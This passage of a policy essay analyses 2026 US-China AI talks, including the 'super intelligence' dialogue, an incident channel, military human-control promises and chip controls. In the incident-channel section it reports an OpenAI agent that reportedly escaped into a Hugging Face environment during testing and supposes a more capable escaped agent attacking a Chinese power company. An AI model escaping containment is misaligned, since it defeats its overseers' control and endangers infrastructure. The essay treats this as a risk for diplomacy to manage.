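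Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement didn't exist, and they don't expect governments to adopt it in one step. In one possible path they sketch, the United States and China start by tracking their own chips and promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next, the two governments would set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after that, while jointly testing ways to verify them.

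## The American–Chinese talks of 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel, one of the early steps Scher and colleagues suggested, but said nothing about notifying each other of training runs. Their presidents discussed AI at meetings in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

Earlier talks had gone badly. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to a 2024 meeting in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted American export controls lifted. Later that year the two governments agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

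### Beijing: China announces a dialogue

After the May summit, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written the following week, notes that the United States had issued no matching statement. President Trump's remarks suggested that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards, and his trade representative said nobody had discussed chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists.

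In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials at first treated Claude Mythos Preview as American hype. They then began to worry that American companies would build strong hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This gave China a new reason to discuss rules on misuse and crisis communication. But Lee adds that China sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so the same model may have encouraged it both to negotiate and to race.

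### Washington: a dialogue and a channel

In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The presidents met on 24 September, and within two days both governments published what they had agreed.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), is nearly the same in substance. The White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

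Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He uses the new term for AI in general, including today's chatbots, so an agreement about "SI" doesn't commit anyone to a position on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans. If the two governments ever negotiate a limit on SI, they will first have to define the term.

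Xi Jinping's own remarks went further than the joint outcomes. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) records him saying that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The second remark was presumably a criticism of American chip controls. Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted AI to stay "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

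### Shenzhen: guardrails without a definition

Eight weeks later, Trump seemed to accept some guardrails after all. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC after the 19 November meeting that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum.

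The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first statement would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Neither statement specifies how much a person has to do, so an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds may count as involved.

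| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | An AI dialogue, with no date |
| Washington, September: dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI", next by November | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, next in November |
| Washington, September: incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
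| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and humans in military decisions | Xi's call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The September outcomes are the best established, because both governments published them in similar words. The two Shenzhen promises come from American television interviews. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole.

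It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue planned for November. The Korea Times interpreted the American fact sheet as referring to the presidents' own meeting. If so, the dialogue was part of a meeting of about an hour that also covered Iran, farm exports and tariffs.

### Competing while they talked

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

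Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel in September, also argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is the case for developing AI quickly. He saw no conflict with the military promise, and he was right, because two countries can race to build a system and still agree not to let it start a war. But a government that thinks its safety depends on staying ahead will find it hard to accept a limit that lets its rival catch up.

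The presidents disagreed publicly about global AI rules, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts their approaches. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology's harmful elements needed careful management. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and in July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

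The two presidents' positions differ less than they appear to. Xi has not publicly proposed a cap on training or offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. China is also behind, so it has less to lose from rules that hold back the leader and much to gain from an end to chip controls. Trump objects to global regulation, but that doesn't strictly rule out a deal between two countries, which is how the MIRI draft treaty would begin. On the evidence so far, neither president has offered to slow his own developers.

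### What a limit would need

The 2026 talks produced none of the four things an agreement would need to slow the race: a limit on what developers may build or run, a way to check compliance, a consequence for breaking the limit, and terms for stolen models.

The promise about military decisions comes closest to a limit, but it restricts only how armed forces use AI. A company could train a superintelligent system and deploy it for its own research without breaking that promise. "Minimum guardrails" might include a limit on training, but the phrase has no agreed meaning yet.

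The dialogue doesn't provide for verification either. Officials exchange views, and neither government has to disclose anything or let anyone in to inspect. Even the military promise would be very hard to check, because an outsider who sees a missile strike can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The published outcomes set no penalty for a breach. Each government could respond with tariffs or chip controls, but both governments already use these for other purposes, so using them wouldn't send a clear signal about AI.

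The outcomes also don't mention stolen weights, although Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors would be a natural place to start on theft. The two governments share an interest in stopping a criminal group that steals a model, but much less of one if the thief works for either of them. They also disagree about whether distillation is theft.

In the first section's calculation, G is the number of months an agreement delays an unsafe developer. So far the talks have left G at zero.

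They have also been slow compared with the technology. The first and third summits were 189 days apart, or about 6.2 months. At AISI's February estimate of the trend, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would have grown in that time by a factor of

$$2^{6.2/4.7} \approx 2.5.$$

Meanwhile, the two governments went from announcing a dialogue to endorsing guardrails they had not defined.

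### What an incident channel can do

The channel is the most practical result of the talks, and some people have compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

A quick warning could help most if a developer lost control of a system. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites the OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into a Hugging Face environment during testing. Suppose a more capable agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese defenders would see an American model attacking them from American servers, and might reasonably conclude that the United States had ordered it. A warning could explain what had happened, list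 the accounts and servers the agent was using, and describe the flaws it exploited. China could then focus on blocking the agent instead of preparing to retaliate.

For this to work, the company has to notice the escape and tell its government quickly, and the government has to be willing to admit it. The other government has to believe the message. A country that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could falsely blame a runaway agent, so a warning is more credible if it comes before the victim complains and contains details that the victim can check. Using the channel for small incidents first would help officials learn whether the other side's reports are accurate.

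How much the talks could help against theft depends largely on who the thief is. If criminals stole an American model and rented computers in China to run it, the United States could describe the stolen files and ask China to search for them. That could lengthen A, the time a thief needs to get a copy running. But the company would have to tell a government it regards as a likely thief that its security had failed, and perhaps reveal some details of the model.

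If the other government had stolen the weights itself, a call wouldn't recover them and would reveal that the victim had noticed. Talking could still make a war by misunderstanding less likely, because each government could explain what it would and wouldn't do next. In *AI 2027*, the response to the theft of Agent-2 included American cyberattacks and military moves around Taiwan, and a channel between the governments might have changed that response.

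The planned military memorandum on crisis communication could help in the same way. In September the two armed forces agreed to sign it "as soon as possible".

Even a communication channel that works well does not slow developers. It carries reports of accidents or thefts after they happen, so a developer could secretly skip safety work without triggering a report until something went wrong.

### Whether dialogue can grow into limits

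Singer thinks narrow talks are worth having because neither country can contain the worst misuse alone. He would begin with how to test models for extreme risks. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, without sharing the exact methods they use to extract dangerous information. He is encouraged that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. An Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's.

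Shared tests would be useful for a later limit, because two governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous ability if they measure it differently. Singer doesn't argue for such a limit, and calls a grand bargain to ease AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more ambitious, and called for the September dialogue to explore limiting the speed of AI development, the idea Amodei was promoting among companies.

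Paul Triolo, another of DigiChina's specialists, suggests that Washington consider including China in shared efforts to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. This would address the fear that Lee described, and it might give China a reason to value the relationship. But a model that is good at finding flaws in one's own software can also be used to find them in other people's.

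A harder problem is what the United States could offer China in return for a limit. China has long wanted the chip controls lifted, but Singer thinks Washington should reject any trade of "chips for safety". His caution makes sense, because China could use the chips at once, while the United States would have to wait to see whether China kept its safety promises. Yet without chips, the United States has little to offer except restraint by its own companies. Chips may also be worth less in a bargain than they were. CSIS reported in May that no H200s had reached China, because China had restricted their purchase.

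Skeptics of the talks point to the subjects the two governments leave out. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the trade and investment boards set up in May "a management device" that excluded AI, advanced chips and military technology. The two governments have since added AI to the talks, but American officials still treat chip controls as a matter for the United States alone. Tsinghua CISS warns that competition may overshadow the dialogue, and adds that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda.

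Distrust need not prevent an agreement. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says of a long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that such talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Verification is meant for parties that share an interest but don't trust each other. But a formal American treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. When Semafor asked senators about an AI channel with China, the Republican James Lankford favoured talks that could lead to some kind of international agreement. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal saw no path to one at present and doubted that China could be trusted.

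The doubters have the better argument about timing. The two governments needed more than a year to agree on one statement about nuclear weapons, which included no inspections, and a limit on training would require far more from both. The supporters are right that talks require little of either government and that a limit would be harder to negotiate without them.

The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), so they may well discuss tariffs instead of AI. They could take a modest but useful step by agreeing on which incidents each side must report and how quickly. Advance notice of the largest training runs would be more useful, because each government would learn something about the other's progress before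 an accident revealed it.
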